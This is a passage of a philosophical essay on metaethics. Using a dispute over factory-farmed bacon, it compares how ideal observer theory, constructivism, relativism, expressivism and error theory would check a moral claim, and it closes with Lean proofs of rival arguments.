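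The American philosopher Roderick Firth proposed one of the best-known accounts of an ideal judge in 1952. On his theory, to call an act wrong is to say that any ideal observer would react to it in a certain way, roughly by disapproving. An ideal observer

- knows all the non-moral facts;
- can imagine them all as vividly as if perceiving them;
- is disinterested, with no stake in how things go for particular people or things;
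- is dispassionate, with no feelings such as love or jealousy towards particular people or things;
- is consistent; and
- is otherwise a normal human being.

Firth drew these traits from how people criticise each other's moral judgments. We discount the opinion of someone who doesn't know the facts, can't picture what the victim went through, or stands to gain.

To check Jane's claim, a verifier would put together a full description of the farm, including what it is like to be a pig that can't turn round and what bacon adds to Eric's life. She would then work out how the observer would react to it. Nobody knows everything, so she could only approximate the observer. She might overlook a fact or fail to imagine the pig's life, and she could easily mistake her own reaction for the observer's.

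The theory does explain why Jane and Eric disagree, which Boyd's theory of reference had difficulty doing. *Absolutist-Dispositional Meta-Ethics and Genuine Moral Disagreement* (2022) defends Firth on this ground. Jane and Eric are both talking about the same kind of observer, but she thinks it would disapprove of the meal and he thinks it would not.

The philosopher Richard Brandt objected that two observers might have all of Firth's traits and still react differently. Those traits exclude favouring particular individuals, but someone who cares less about pigs than about dogs, whichever pigs and dogs they are, isn't doing that. So one ideal observer of factory farming might care about the pigs and another might not.

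If ideal observers disagree, Jane's claim is false, because "wrong" requires that every ideal observer would disapprove. Eric is then correct to deny that eating the meat is wrong, but he would be mistaken to say that every ideal observer would approve of it. A defender of Firth could add traits until the observers agreed, for example by requiring equal concern for every animal that can suffer. That would settle the dispute in Jane's favour by definition, and Eric could just as easily add a trait that settled it in his.

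### Choosing without knowing who you are

In Rawls's procedure, people choose principles for their society from what he called the original position. They are behind a veil of ignorance, which means they don't know their class, talents or religion. Rawls thought that whatever principles they agreed on would be just, because nobody could tailor them to suit himself.

Rawls designed this procedure for the main institutions of a society, not for every moral question. He thought that cruelty to animals was wrong, but he didn't see a natural way to extend the theory to them. Some philosophers, including Mark Rowlands, have proposed that the people choosing should not know their species either.

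We can see how much this matters by using the invented figures from the welfare example. Each person gains 20 units from bacon, and the farms raise half a pig per person, whose life is 100 units worse than no life at all. Under a ban, people gain nothing and the pigs never exist, so every position counts as 0. If the farms are legal and the choosers might turn out to be pigs, one position in three is a pig's, and the average is

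(2/3 × 20) − (1/3 × 100) = −20.

A ban is therefore better on average. If the pigs' lives are only 30 units worse than no life, the average is about +3, and allowing the farms is better. The economist John Harsanyi argued that people choosing in ignorance should choose the option with the best average. Rawls argued that they should make the worst position as good as possible, because so much is at stake and they know so little.

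| Who the choosers might turn out to be | How they choose | If a pig's loss is 100 | If a pig's loss is 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| People only | Either way | Allow the farms | Allow the farms |
| People or pigs | Best average | Ban them | Allow them |
| People or pigs | Best worst position | Ban them | Ban them |

A verifier could get the arithmetic wrong, but the greater danger is that she applies the wrong procedure. Timmons has objected that constructivists cannot choose between rival procedures without begging the question. Naturalists have the same problem in deciding which property to measure.

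Shafer-Landau turns this into a dilemma. If nothing constrains the procedure, its results are arbitrary. If moral standards constrain it, then the procedure didn't produce those standards, and the realist was right about them. Scanlon accepts part of this argument. He thinks an act is wrong if any principles that nobody could reasonably reject would forbid it, but he doesn't think a procedure creates the reasons people have for rejecting a principle. So he is a constructivist about right and wrong, but not about reasons in general.

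### What reasoning itself requires

Korsgaard tries to escape the dilemma by deriving the constraints from reasoning itself, so that nobody who reasons can refuse them. Building on Kant, she argues that people can step back from a desire and ask whether it gives them a reason to act. To answer, they rely on some description under which they value themselves. In her example, Camille is an artist, a French citizen and Auguste's lover, and each role gives her obligations. But the roles bind her only because she endorses them on reflection, and she couldn't endorse anything without the capacity to reflect and choose, which Korsgaard calls humanity. So if Camille values anything, she must value her own humanity, and consistency requires her to value everyone else's. A gangster who lives by the Mafia's code violates this requirement, and so fails as a rational agent.

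To check Jane's claim, a Kantian verifier would first state the principle on which Eric acts, perhaps "I will buy the cheapest meat, however the animals lived". She would then ask whether he could will that everyone act on it. Kant's classic example of a principle that fails is the false promise. If everyone made false promises, nobody would believe a promise, and making one would be pointless. Eric's principle doesn't defeat itself like this, because we can easily imagine everyone buying cheap meat. The verifier's hardest task is to describe the principle correctly. "I will lie whenever it suits me" fails, but a liar's principle might pass if he described it so narrowly that it applied only to him and only today.

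Valuing humanity doesn't obviously protect the pigs either, since they can't step back from their desires. Kant thought that we owe animals nothing directly, and that cruelty to them is wrong because it makes us worse towards people. Korsgaard disagrees, arguing that when we treat our own comfort and freedom from pain as worth pursuing, we value what is good for us as animals, which commits us to valuing it in other animals. Kant and Korsgaard start from much the same standard but reach different views of what people owe pigs.

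Critics also question the step from valuing things to valuing humanity, because a condition of something's value need not be valuable itself. A brave rescue from a burning house is valuable, for example, but the fire that makes it possible isn't. Korsgaard replies that some standards are part of being a certain kind of thing. A structure that provides no shelter isn't a house, and she thinks that someone who doesn't follow the principles of practical reason isn't really acting. Enoch asks why anyone should care about that, since a person could be content to be something very like an agent, without the commitments that Korsgaard thinks come with being one.

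### Starting from a person's own values

Sharon Street agrees with Korsgaard that nothing is valuable independently of people's valuing it, but she denies that reasoning alone implies any particular values. She thinks we start from the values we happen to have. In *What is Constructivism in Ethics and Metaethics?* (2010), Street argues that we should define constructivism by a practical standpoint instead of a procedure. Roughly, a claim about what someone has reason to do is true if it follows from that person's own values and the non-moral facts.

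A verifier therefore has to know whose standpoint she is checking. For Eric, she would list what he values, correct his factual mistakes and work out what follows. If he objects to the tiny dog crate because the dog would suffer, he has reason to object to the farm as well, whether or not he has noticed. If he objects because people owe loyalty to animals they have taken in, he may have no reason to object to the farm. The verifier could go wrong by taking his word for what he values, since people often misjudge this, or by missing something his values imply. The same meal might get a different verdict if she checked it against Jane's values.

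Street imagines an ideally coherent Caligula, a person like the Roman emperor who values other people's suffering above everything else, knows all the facts, and has no conflicting values. She accepts that, on her view, he has reason to torture people for fun, though many philosophers find this intolerable.

She adds that we have reasons of our own to stop him, and that nobody we know is much like him. She compares moral commitments to love, which depends on the accidents of a person's life but still has a powerful hold on them. Michael Bratman objects that the strength of love's hold is different from its authority. Korsgaard thinks Caligula is incoherent after all, because he relies on his own humanity while holding everyone else's worthless. This reply succeeds only if her argument that valuing anything commits a person to valuing humanity does.

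James Lenman, who combines constructivism with expressivism, gives a different answer. He thinks people have to work out their values together, in a community that lasts over time, so a lone Caligula can't settle what counts as a reason just by being consistent. On this view, Caligula's failure is political and need not be a flaw in his reflection. This answer works well for Caligula's human victims but less well for the pigs, which can't take part in the discussion.

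### Why the conditions have to be ideal

Each of these philosophers corrects people's actual judgments by adding information, removing bias or insisting on consistency. In "Why Idealize?" (2005), Enoch asks what justifies these corrections. If you want to know the time, it makes sense to put a new battery in your watch, because the time doesn't depend on what the watch reads. If the reading *made* it noon, then whatever the watch read would be right, and a new battery would be pointless. A realist can say that informed and impartial judges are better at detecting what is right, but a constructivist can't, because on his view there is nothing to detect.

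Enoch considers other justifications for appealing to ideal judges. One is that they may give more plausible verdicts than real judges, but he thinks a theory needs some further rationale, or the ideal conditions will look ad hoc. Another is that in practice we trust people more when they understand what they are judging. Enoch thinks this is because most of us believe, rightly or wrongly, that such people are tracking facts about value. He allows that a constructivist who openly sets out to revise our ordinary idea of value is in a better position.

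Sobel (2009) replies in *Subjectivism and Idealization* on behalf of theories on which a person's good depends on what she would want. In his example, a woman longs to marry her high school sweetheart and doesn't know that they are incompatible. She wants the marriage she falsely imagines, and in that sense she doesn't want the one she would actually get. More information would give her desires that respond to the real options. Sobel compares this to a careful test of which ice cream someone likes best. The testers clean her palate between flavours and vary the order so that she can tell what each flavour is like, and they can do this without assuming that she ought to prefer pistachio. Enoch answered in *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook*.

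Sobel's reply gives constructivists a good reason to want a judge who knows the facts and can imagine them vividly, but no reason to want an impartial one. An observer who didn't grasp what the pigs go through would be judging an imaginary farm. But Eric may care more about people than about pigs while knowing exactly what both feel. Rawls required impartiality because he thought of people as free and equal. That is a moral idea, so the procedure rests on at least one moral idea that it doesn't produce.

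### When the order of the arguments matters

Sobel concedes that perfect information may be impossible even in principle. Nobody could learn from experience what each of her possible first kisses would have been like, because after one of them, no other kiss could be her first. Her reaction to any experience may depend on what came before it.

The same can happen with arguments. Suppose that Eric considers three claims, one at a time, and accepts each of them unless it conflicts with something he has already accepted:

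- It is wrong to keep a dog in a tiny crate to save money.
- It is wrong to cause any animal serious suffering for a small benefit.
- The pig farm does nothing wrong.

Given the facts about the farm, the general principle about animals conflicts with the claim about the farm, and the claim about the dog is consistent with either. Eric can consider the three claims in six orders. He condemns the farm in the three orders where the general principle comes before the claim about the farm, and excuses it in the other three. He considers the same claims every time and never contradicts himself.

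This is a crude model, and someone working towards reflective equilibrium would go back and reconsider. But he would need some basis for deciding which claim to give up. If he relied on his confidence in each claim, that might depend on which he had held longest. Firth could reply that an ideal observer doesn't learn the facts in any order, because it knows them all at once. Yet it is otherwise a normal human being, and normal human beings acquire their concerns in some order over the course of a life.

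### One answer, several or none

A procedure gives one answer to a question if everyone who runs it properly gets the same result, from any permitted starting point and in any permitted order. *Moral Deference and Deference to an Epistemic Peer* compares constructivists in much this way. If Korsgaard is right, every agent shares the commitment that makes some acts wrong, so those acts are wrong no matter who is asking. David Velleman holds that all agents aim to understand themselves. On his view, moral facts may vary between people's perspectives, but all perspectives share a few general themes. For constructivists like Street, nothing guarantees that perspectives share even these themes.

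Where the results differ, a constructivist can treat each one as correct relative to its starting point, so Jane and Eric may both be right by their own values. Or the constructivist can count a claim as correct only if every proper run of the procedure supports it. Then there may be no correct answer, and a sound verifier would have to reject both "the farm is wrong" and "the farm does nothing wrong".

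A procedure can also specify too little to produce a result. The Kantian philosopher Onora O'Neill asks which principles many people who depend on one another could share. She concludes that they can't share principles of deceiving or coercing each other, but accepts that many moral questions need further argument. Rawls's procedure is incomplete in another way, since it gives no answer about the pigs until someone decides whether they are behind the veil.

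Constructivists often claim an advantage over realists on moral knowledge, though the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Moral Disagreement* cites a critic who disputes it. The claim is plausible once everyone has agreed on a procedure, because there is then nothing to know beyond what careful reasoning would reach. Agreeing on a procedure is harder. Jane and Eric could run Rawls's procedure correctly both with pigs behind the veil and without them. They would get different verdicts on the farm, and neither would be evidence about whether pigs belong behind the veil.

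## Relativism, expressivism and error theory: correctness without independent moral facts

Jane and Eric couldn't agree on which procedure to run, and running one couldn't settle the question. Relativists explain this by saying that she has her standards, he has his, and there are no further standards above both. Expressivists and error theorists also deny that an independent moral fact decides between them. Expressivists think Jane isn't trying to describe such a fact when she condemns the farm, while error theorists think she is trying and can't succeed.

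### Relativism: whose standards?

Harman, who doubted that moral facts explain what we observe, thought that right and wrong are relative in much the way motion is. A passenger asleep on a train is at rest relative to her seat but moving at a hundred miles an hour relative to the track, and nobody can say whether she is moving without choosing something to measure her motion against. On the version of relativism that interested Harman most, moral judgments are implicitly relative to one or another morality. *What Is Harman Style Relativism* quotes his formula for the conditions under which such judgments are true. Roughly, "It would be wrong of Eric to buy the bacon" is short for "Relative to moral framework M, it would be wrong of Eric to buy the bacon". Lomasky points out in *Harman's Moral Relativism* that Harman proposed this only for a subclass of moral judgments, so it may not cover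 everything we say about good and evil.

Jane will object that she has no framework in mind and means that the purchase is wrong, full stop. Harman, in *Relativism Truth and Testing*, thinks that even if relativism is true, concluding that everything she says about right and wrong is false would be as implausible as concluding that everything people say about motion is false. People who say that a train is moving respond to its motion relative to some obvious framework, usually the ground, whether they realise it or not, so it makes sense to count what they say as true.

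To check Jane's claim, a verifier has to pick a framework, find out what it contains, and apply it to the farm. Suppose she picks the standards of Jane's home town, where four people in five say it is not wrong to eat factory-farmed pork. A survey of these opinions would be a poor check because it records the townspeople's verdicts rather than their standards. Some of them may not know how the pigs live, and others may never have thought about what their principles imply. The verifier would learn more from what people in the town blame each other for, what they teach their children, and which excuses they accept. She might find that they condemn anyone who makes an animal suffer for a trivial gain, but have never connected this with the farm. Jane's claim would then be true relative to the town's standards, even though most of the town denies it.

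This is ordinary psychology and sociology, and it has a ground truth, because the town's standards don't depend on what Jane or the researcher concludes about them. That truth can be hard to find, though. If the town has put up with the farm for fifty years, it may have been breaking its own rule about animals, or the rule may always have had an exception for livestock. The researcher also has to decide which group to study. Jane may belong to a town, a family, a church and a vegetarian society, and her claim may be true relative to one and false relative to another. A relativist can reply that there is nothing more to find out, just as there is nothing more to find out about the passenger once we know her speed relative to the seat and the track. But Jane may want to say that her whole town has the wrong standards, and if "wrong" means "wrong by the town's standards", that claim can't be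 true.

### How the quarrel can disappear

One could avoid the question of which group to study by treating each speaker as a group of one. On the crudest form of subjectivism, a speaker who calls an act wrong is reporting that she disapproves of it. To check Jane's claim that eating meat is wrong, a verifier would only have to find out whether she disapproves of it, perhaps by asking her or by watching whether she eats meat when it is offered. She would nearly always be right.

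According to simple subjectivism, a moral claim reports the speaker's own attitude. When one person says that eating meat is wrong, she reports that she disapproves of it, and when another denies it, he reports that he doesn't. Both reports can be true, so they no more contradict each other than one person's "I have a headache" contradicts another's "I don't". Moore made this objection in 1912. The exchange is a standard example of moral disagreement, so a theory that implies the two people don't disagree is probably wrong about what they mean.

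Group relativism does better when the two people share standards. If Jane and Eric are both talking about the same town's standards, only one of them can be right about what those standards imply. When they don't share standards, Moore's objection applies again. David Wong and several other relativists answer it by treating moral disagreement as a conflict of attitudes. If a person's moral standards consist of attitudes, Jane and Eric can both say something true and still disagree, because she wants the canteen to stop serving the bacon and he wants it to continue. But a relativist who accepts this has adopted the expressivist's account of disagreement and, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes, may have little reason left to insist that moral judgments are beliefs.

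### Disagreement without a mistake

Other relativists hold that two people can contradict each other without either being mistaken. Kölbel's *Faultless disagreement* defines such a disagreement as one in which two thinkers take opposite sides on one proposition and neither is at fault. He mostly uses matters of taste, where he finds the idea most intuitive. If Jane thinks that olives are delicious and Eric thinks they aren't, neither would obviously improve by changing their mind. Kölbel thinks this might also happen with other subjects, including moral value.

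There is a short argument that it never happens. It needs only the principle that anyone who denies something true has made a mistake.

1. Jane judges that eating the meat is wrong, and Eric judges that it isn't.
2. Suppose that neither of them has made a mistake.
3. If eating the meat is wrong, Eric has denied something true, so he has made a mistake. That contradicts step 2, so eating the meat isn't wrong.
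4. But if it isn't wrong, Jane has denied something true, so she has made a mistake. That contradicts step 2 as well.
5. So step 2 is false, and it can't be that neither has made a mistake.

Kölbel and John MacFarlane have defended assessor relativism, according to which the truth of a proposition can depend on the standards of whoever is assessing it. On this view, when Jane affirms a moral claim and Eric denies it, they disagree about the same proposition. The argument that they can't both be right works as long as one person assesses both beliefs, because that person will find at most one of them true. But Jane's belief is true by her standards and Eric's is true by his, so neither is mistaken by their own standards.

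Critics doubt that this deserves the name "faultless", because everyone who assesses the dispute, Jane and Eric included, has to say that one of them believes something false. Paul Boghossian has argued for this sort of reason that relativism about truth does not make any disagreement faultless. Crispin Wright once favoured a solution based on intuitionistic logic, which rejects some classical rules of inference. In that logic, the claim that Jane and Eric cannot both be faultless does not entail that one of them is at fault. But in *Alethic pluralism, deflationism, and faultless disagreement*, Wright (2021) argues that neither relativism nor his earlier proposal gives a satisfactory account, and that the solution lies in alethic pluralism, the view that there is more than one way of being true.

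*Disagreement, relativism and doxastic revision* (2014) raises a different doubt. Disagreement often gives people a reason to reconsider. If two inspectors count the pigs in a shed and get 212 and 214, both should recount. But if Jane knew that Eric's denial was faultless, it would give her no reason to reconsider, which suggests that relativists have preserved something other than disagreement. A relativist could answer that Jane rarely knows this in advance. Eric may share her standards and have misapplied them, or she may have misapplied them herself, so she has reason to check. This answer no longer works once they have ruled out such mistakes.

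Some philosophers use "faultless" more weakly. Davis, in *Faultless disagreement, cognitive command, and epistemic peers*, discusses a view that Wright once held and later gave up. On this view, two people with all the relevant information and the same standards can disagree without either reasoning badly, yet only one of them is right. Realists can accept that, because on their view careful reasoning can still miss the truth. The assessor relativist means something stronger, that each belief is true by its holder's standards. A verifier must therefore know whose standards to use before she can check a claim. If she uses Jane's, she accepts Jane's claim, and if she uses Eric's, she rejects it. She can't check which result was correct, because that check would need someone's standards too.

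### Expressivism: a judgment that isn't a description

Expressivists think that when Jane calls the farm wrong, she expresses disapproval without reporting anything, even about herself. Similarly, someone who shouts "Ouch!" expresses pain without saying that they are in pain. A. J. Ayer, an early defender of the idea, thought that "Stealing money is wrong" states nothing true or false, and is more like saying "Stealing money!!" in a tone of special horror. R. M. Hare compared moral judgments to commands that the speaker is willing to apply to everyone, and Allan Gibbard compares them to plans.

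Expressivism explains the quarrel with Eric better than subjectivism does. C. L. Stevenson described moral disagreement as a clash of attitudes. If the attitudes are desires, two people disagree when their desires can't both be satisfied, as when one wants the farm closed and the other wants it open. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists other points that expressivists claim in their favour. Moral disputes are often heated and hard to settle, as clashes of feeling are. People also seem reluctant to defer to experts about morality. We believe geologists about plate tectonics, but it would be odd for Eric to conclude that eating bacon is wrong only because a professor of ethics had told him so. If his judgment is supposed to express his own attitude, her expertise isn't enough to give him that attitude.

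On Ayer's version, a verifier can check the facts behind Jane's disapproval and whether she is sincere, but there is no moral claim to check. That makes it hard to see how moral arguments work. Suppose Jane reasons that tormenting dogs for money is wrong, and that if tormenting dogs for money is wrong, so is tormenting pigs for money. She concludes that tormenting pigs for money is wrong. The argument looks valid, meaning that its conclusion must be true if its premises are. But if "wrong" only expresses disapproval, the premises aren't true or false. Jane also expresses no disapproval when she says the "if" part, because Eric could accept the conditional while thinking both practices fine. Expressivists have put a great deal of work into solving this difficulty, known as the Frege–Geach problem.

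In his quasi-realism, Simon Blackburn starts from an expressivist account of moral judgment and tries to justify talking as realists do. He relies mainly on minimalism about truth, the view that calling a claim true adds nothing to making the claim. Someone who says that stealing is wrong expresses disapproval of it, and if she adds "and that's true", she only expresses the disapproval again. Saying that it is a fact that stealing is wrong, or that stealing has the property of being wrong, likewise adds nothing. Even "Torture would be wrong whatever anyone thought of it" can express disapproval of torture in all circumstances, including those in which people have come to like it.

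A quasi-realist can say that Jane's claim is true and that Eric is mistaken. But on this view, when Jane asks a verifier whether it is true that eating the meat is wrong, she is asking the verifier to make up her own mind about eating the meat, not to check whether a sentence matches a moral fact.

A quasi-realist who succeeds completely may be hard to tell apart from a realist. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Realism*, the difference is that quasi-realists deny that moral facts explain anything. That puts Blackburn closer to Harman than to Sturgeon in the dispute over the burning cat example. Bart Streumer argued in 2024 that quasi-realists who also adopt the realist's remarks about explanation and reality end up believing realism, so nobody can believe quasi-realism, even though it may be true. Lillehammer and Möller (2025), in *We Can Believe Quasi-Realism*,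 reply that someone who adopted all these remarks would still be using them to express attitudes, and would be wrong to think she had become a realist. They also suggest that once the quasi-realist has reinterpreted everything, there may be no deeper sense in which moral judgments either are or aren't "really" beliefs.

### Could I be mistaken?

Desires aren't mistaken in the way beliefs are. If Eric believes there is bacon in the fridge and there isn't, he has made a mistake, but if he merely wants there to be bacon, he is only disappointed. So an expressivist has to explain what Eric is thinking when he says, "I think eating this is fine, but I might be wrong."

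On Blackburn's account, a person who worries that their moral opinion is mistaken is worrying that it would not survive if they improved in the qualities they admire in a judge, such as information, sensitivity, maturity, imagination and coherence. Having seen other people form bad opinions because they lacked these qualities, they would be "unpardonably smug" to think that the same never happens to them.

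In *Error and the Limits of Quasi-Realism*, Bex-Priestley (2018) pictures this as a Great Hall of hypothetical observers, with the better informed further north and the more sensitive further east. He places himself at sensitivity level 9 and information level 12. He admires Irene, who stands at 97 and 99, and when he doubts his view that it was wrong to invade Iraq in 2003, he allows that Irene may disagree. But Irene may admire Jon, who may admire somebody else, until perhaps the line reaches Edna, who wouldn't change anything about her situation. The line could also lead back to Irene, or go on for ever, in which case what matters is whether the observers eventually stop changing their minds.

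This resembles a constructivist's appeal to ideal judges, but Bex-Priestley says that the observers' agreement doesn't make a judgment true. Expressivists leave the question of what makes the farm wrong to ordinary moral argument, and the answer will probably involve the pigs. So Eric checks his view by learning more about the farm, imagining it more vividly, looking for conflicts in his own thinking, and seeing whether he still holds the view. He can do this badly, for instance by stopping as soon as he feels comfortable.

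### Egan's objection

Blackburn's account handles everyday doubts well, and Andy Egan, its best-known critic, grants that it explains many of our concerns about moral error. In 2007 Egan, in *Quasi-realism and fundamental moral error*, argued that it breaks down for fundamental error. He calls a belief stable if no change that the believer would endorse as an improvement would lead her to abandon it. A fundamental error is a stable belief that is mistaken. Egan thinks that quasi-realists end up with three claims that can't all be true:

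- There is no kind of moral error that other people can make but that I am guaranteed in advance not to make.
- People's stable moral beliefs can be mistaken.
- My own stable moral beliefs can't be mistaken.

Quasi-realists want to say that they are no more immune to moral error than anyone else, because denying it seems smug. Other people's moral beliefs seem able to be mistaken even when they are stable, meaning that no improvement by the believer's own lights would lead them to abandon the belief. A coherent Caligula, for example, would go on approving of torture however much he improved by his own lights. But on Blackburn's account my own stable beliefs can't be mistaken, because to think that one of my beliefs might be mistaken is to think that some improvement might lead me to abandon it. I can still think that Caligula is mistaken, because the improvements I have in mind for him are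 the ones that I endorse and he doesn't.

Blackburn replied that Egan had confused two kinds of stability. A belief that would survive every change that *I regard* as an improvement might not survive every change that *is* one. Sebastian Köhler objected that this doesn't explain what state of mind a person is in when she thinks, "My belief is stable, but it might be mistaken." Quasi-realists have promised to explain such thoughts in terms of attitudes, so they can't simply assume the realist's distinction.

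Ridge (2015), in *I Might Be Fundamentally Mistaken*, distinguishes three senses in which a belief could be stable. It could survive changes I endorse now, changes I would endorse looking back at the end, or changes I would endorse at each stage as they happened. He chooses the last, because a believer has no rational way to give up a belief that is stable in this sense. He then argues that Egan confuses "would" with "could". I can believe that the sun will rise tomorrow and still allow that it might not. In the same way, Eric can believe that his view of the farm would survive every improvement and still allow that it might not. Only someone *certain* that his view is stable has to call it immune from error, and he was already smug to be so certain. Ridge's solution needs an expressivist account of being more or less confident in a moral claim, and he admits that he assumes there is one.

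Bex-Priestley thinks this isn't enough. Eric can ask what follows if his view is stable without being certain that it is. On the expressivist account, he has to accept that if his view is stable, it is true, because he considers a change an improvement exactly when he approves of it. A realist can reject that conditional. So quasi-realists can't say everything that realists say, and Bex-Priestley concludes that Blackburn's project, as Blackburn first described it, fails.

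Bex-Priestley doesn't think this does expressivism much harm. Eric can still doubt every one of his moral opinions, including the most basic, but he can't coherently think that his mistakes are beyond his power to correct. Nor does he have to feel superior to the people around him, since he can learn from experience that they can correct their mistakes too. *Gibbardian Humility* (2014) offers a related defence. It treats smugness as a vice with a corresponding virtue, and its abstract suggests that looking closely at what is bad about smugness makes the worry less serious. Bex-Priestley even sees an advantage for expressivism here, because realists have to explain why they are likelier than Caligula to have access to the moral facts.

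His defence is convincing for one person working out what to think, but less so when two people have finished and still disagree. Suppose that Jane and Eric have each improved in every way they endorse, and that she still condemns the farm while he still excuses it. Each must conclude that the other has made a mistake and can't correct it. Ridge points out that if quasi-realism gives anyone a guarantee against such mistakes, everyone who accepts quasi-realism can claim the same guarantee. Bex-Priestley mentions two ways of avoiding the clash. One could hope that everyone's improvements would lead to the same judgments, or say that each person's settled judgments are true for that person, which is close to relativism.

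### Error theory: a verifier that always says no

Error theorists agree with realists that Jane is trying to say something true about the farm, and that she would succeed if the farm had the property of being wrong. But they think nothing has that property, so she fails, much as someone who says "God loves you" fails if atheists are right. J. L. Mackie, the Australian philosopher who gave the view its name in 1977, thought that moral claims presuppose objective demands on us. Such a demand would give Eric a reason not to buy the bacon whatever he cared about, and Mackie found nothing in the world that could do that. He also argued from the variety of moral codes, but that argument is about disagreement and needs separate treatment.

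If Mackie is right, a verifier that rejects every claim ascribing a moral property is sound, because it never accepts an incorrect claim, and complete, because there are no correct ones to miss. It is also useless, because it gives the same answer about the farm, the burning cat and a rescue from a burning house.

The answer doesn't support Eric either. Error theorists accept that eating the meat is not wrong, just as anyone can accept that a dog is not a unicorn. In ordinary conversation, "It isn't wrong" suggests that eating the meat is permissible, but error theorists think nothing has the property of being morally permissible, so the verifier rejects that claim too. It can accept "Jane believes that eating the meat is wrong", because that claim is about Jane and could be true whatever the farm is like.

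Critics attack the error theory at two points. Some agree with Mackie that objective demands would be very strange, but deny that ordinary moral talk presupposes them. Others accept that it presupposes them, but see nothing strange about them. Sayre-McCord's comparison with standards for good arguments applies here too, though an error theorist may reply that reasons for action depend on our aims and reasons for belief don't. There is no agreed test for what a way of talking presupposes. David Lewis thought Mackie was right, strictly speaking, but that we could loosely apply the word "value" to something that nearly fits it. He said the choice between these ways of speaking was mainly a matter of temperament. Harman's remark about motion raises the same choice. Someone who discovers that nothing moves absolutely can say that nothing has ever moved, or can go on saying that trains move.

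### What error theorists put in its place

Error theorists disagree about what people should do with moral language once they know about the error. Abolitionists want to drop it almost entirely. Jane could still tell Eric that the pigs are suffering, that she hates it, and that he would hate it too if he spent a day in the shed, and a verifier could check all three claims. The verifier could also check, as Street's did, whether Eric's own values give him a reason to stop buying bacon, but an abolitionist wouldn't call the result a moral truth.

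Fictionalists want to keep using moral language without asserting things with it. A person who tells a story about unicorns isn't committed to their existence, and Jane could likewise go on saying that the farm is wrong without believing that anything has the property of wrongness. Jonas Olson, who has defended the error theory at length, recommends neither option. He thinks people should keep their ordinary moral beliefs in daily life and attend to the error theory when they are doing philosophy.

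Under fictionalism, a verifier can't check moral claims the way we check claims about other stories. We can look in the books to confirm that Sherlock Holmes lives in Baker Street, but the moral story has no author and no agreed text. If Jane's version says that pigs matter and Eric's says that only people and pets do, each can be right about their own version. A social scientist could help them work out which version would be more useful for everyone to adopt, but they would first have to agree on what makes a version useful and whether benefits to pigs count.

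### Their answers to the four questions

| | Relativism | Expressivism | Error theory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fact: is Jane's claim correct? | It is correct or incorrect relative to a given set of standards | Anyone who condemns the meal can call it correct, and in doing so takes Jane's side | No, and neither is the claim that the meal is permissible |
| Access: can anyone know? | Yes, by learning what the standards are and what they imply | A quasi-realist can say yes, and say that Jane knows it | There is no moral truth to know, though people can know the facts about the farm |
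| Method: how would one find out? | Study the group or person, then apply the standards to the farm | Improve one's own judgment and see what survives | Reject every claim that ascribes a moral property |
| Confirmation: can one tell that the method is reliable? | Largely, by predicting how people will judge new cases | Only by standards that one already endorses | Only by showing that the error theory is true |

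Of these views, relativism makes moral claims easiest to confirm. If the researcher thinks the town's standards condemn the farm, she can predict that people will change their minds after watching a film of the sheds, then show them the film to test her prediction. An evaluator might similarly test an AI system against its developer's published values. The researcher can improve her method by finding where its predictions fail. The results show how well she understands the town, but Jane may still wonder whether she ought to care what the town thinks.

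An expressivist who has changed her mind several times after learning more, and thinks each new opinion better than the last, has some reason to think that learning more improves her opinions. But she is judging her old opinions by her present ones, and Caligula could review his past in the same way and conclude that his opinions had improved too.

Nobody can test the error theorist's verifier by running it, because it rejects Jane's claim whether or not the error theory is true. If the theory is false, the verifier avoids accepting false moral claims only because it accepts no moral claims.

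## What a proof checker settles, in mathematics and in ethics

A mathematician seems much better placed than Jane. A mathematician who claims a theorem can publish a proof, and if anyone doubts it, she can write it out in full for a checker such as Lean. The American philosopher James Rachels used this contrast to challenge people who claim moral knowledge. Clarke-Doane (2014), in *Moral Epistemology*, quotes his remark that "in mathematics there are proofs", but that we can't reach moral facts by such familiar methods.

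Wei Dai, a contributor to the web forum LessWrong, gave a fuller version in *Morality Isn't Logical*. Every system of logic he knows of defines what counts as a proof and has a way to verify, with a high degree of certainty, whether an argument is one. If the system is consistent, meaning that nobody can derive both a claim and its denial in it, we can accept a proved theorem without worrying that someone will later prove the opposite. We can't rely on moral arguments in this way, because people overturn them with other moral arguments all the time. Jane might argue that since Eric wouldn't crate a dog like that, he shouldn't pay for crated pigs. Eric could instead decide that since there is nothing wrong with crating pigs, he was too strict about the dog. Dai adds that, for all we know, a person thinking about fairness is on a random walk, and would have reached a different view had she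 met the same arguments in another order, as Eric did with his three claims about animals.

One reader answered Dai with a proof: every act of lying is morally prohibited, this act would be a lie, so this act is morally prohibited. Another reader pointed out that it seems better to lie to a terrorist than to tell him the launch codes for nuclear weapons, in which case the first premise is false. The proof is still valid, which is all a proof checker tests, because the objection is only to the truth of that premise.

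### One inconsistency, four arguments

Suppose Jane writes out her argument about Eric's bacon like this:

1. If the farm causes serious suffering for a small benefit, then what it does is wrong.
2. The farm causes serious suffering for a small benefit.
3. If what the farm does is wrong, then buying its bacon is wrong.

Therefore, buying its bacon is wrong.

Let S stand for "the farm causes serious suffering for a small benefit", F for "what the farm does is wrong" and B for "buying the farm's bacon is wrong". In Lean the argument takes one line, with the premises in brackets, the conclusion after the colon and the proof after the `:=` sign.

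```
example (p1 : S → F) (p2 : S) (p3 : F → B) : B := p3 (p1 p2)
```

Lean accepts this once the user has declared S, F and B to be propositions. Now suppose Eric accepts premises 2 and 3 but is certain that there is nothing wrong with buying bacon. He can write a line of his own, in which ¬ means "not":

```
example (e : ¬B) (p2 : S) (p3 : F → B) : ¬(S → F) := fun p1 => e (p3 (p1 p2))
```

Lean accepts Eric's argument too. He has used Jane's own reasoning to argue from the denial of her conclusion to the denial of her principle about suffering. Philosophers do this so often, and not only in ethics, that they have a saying, "One person's modus ponens is another's modus tollens." Modus ponens uses "if P, then Q" to argue from P to Q, while modus tollens uses it to argue from not-Q to not-P.

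The two results don't conflict, because neither shows whether buying the bacon is wrong. Jane's three premises and Eric's claim that buying it isn't wrong can't all be true, so any three of these four claims imply that the fourth is false.

| Claims used as premises | Claim that must then be false | Position this leads to |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 2 and 3 | Buying the bacon isn't wrong | Jane's |
| 2, 3 and "buying the bacon isn't wrong" | 1 | The farm does nothing wrong, despite the suffering |
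| 1, 2 and "buying the bacon isn't wrong" | 3 | The farm does wrong, but its customers don't |
| 1, 3 and "buying the bacon isn't wrong" | 2 | The farm doesn't cause serious suffering for a small benefit |

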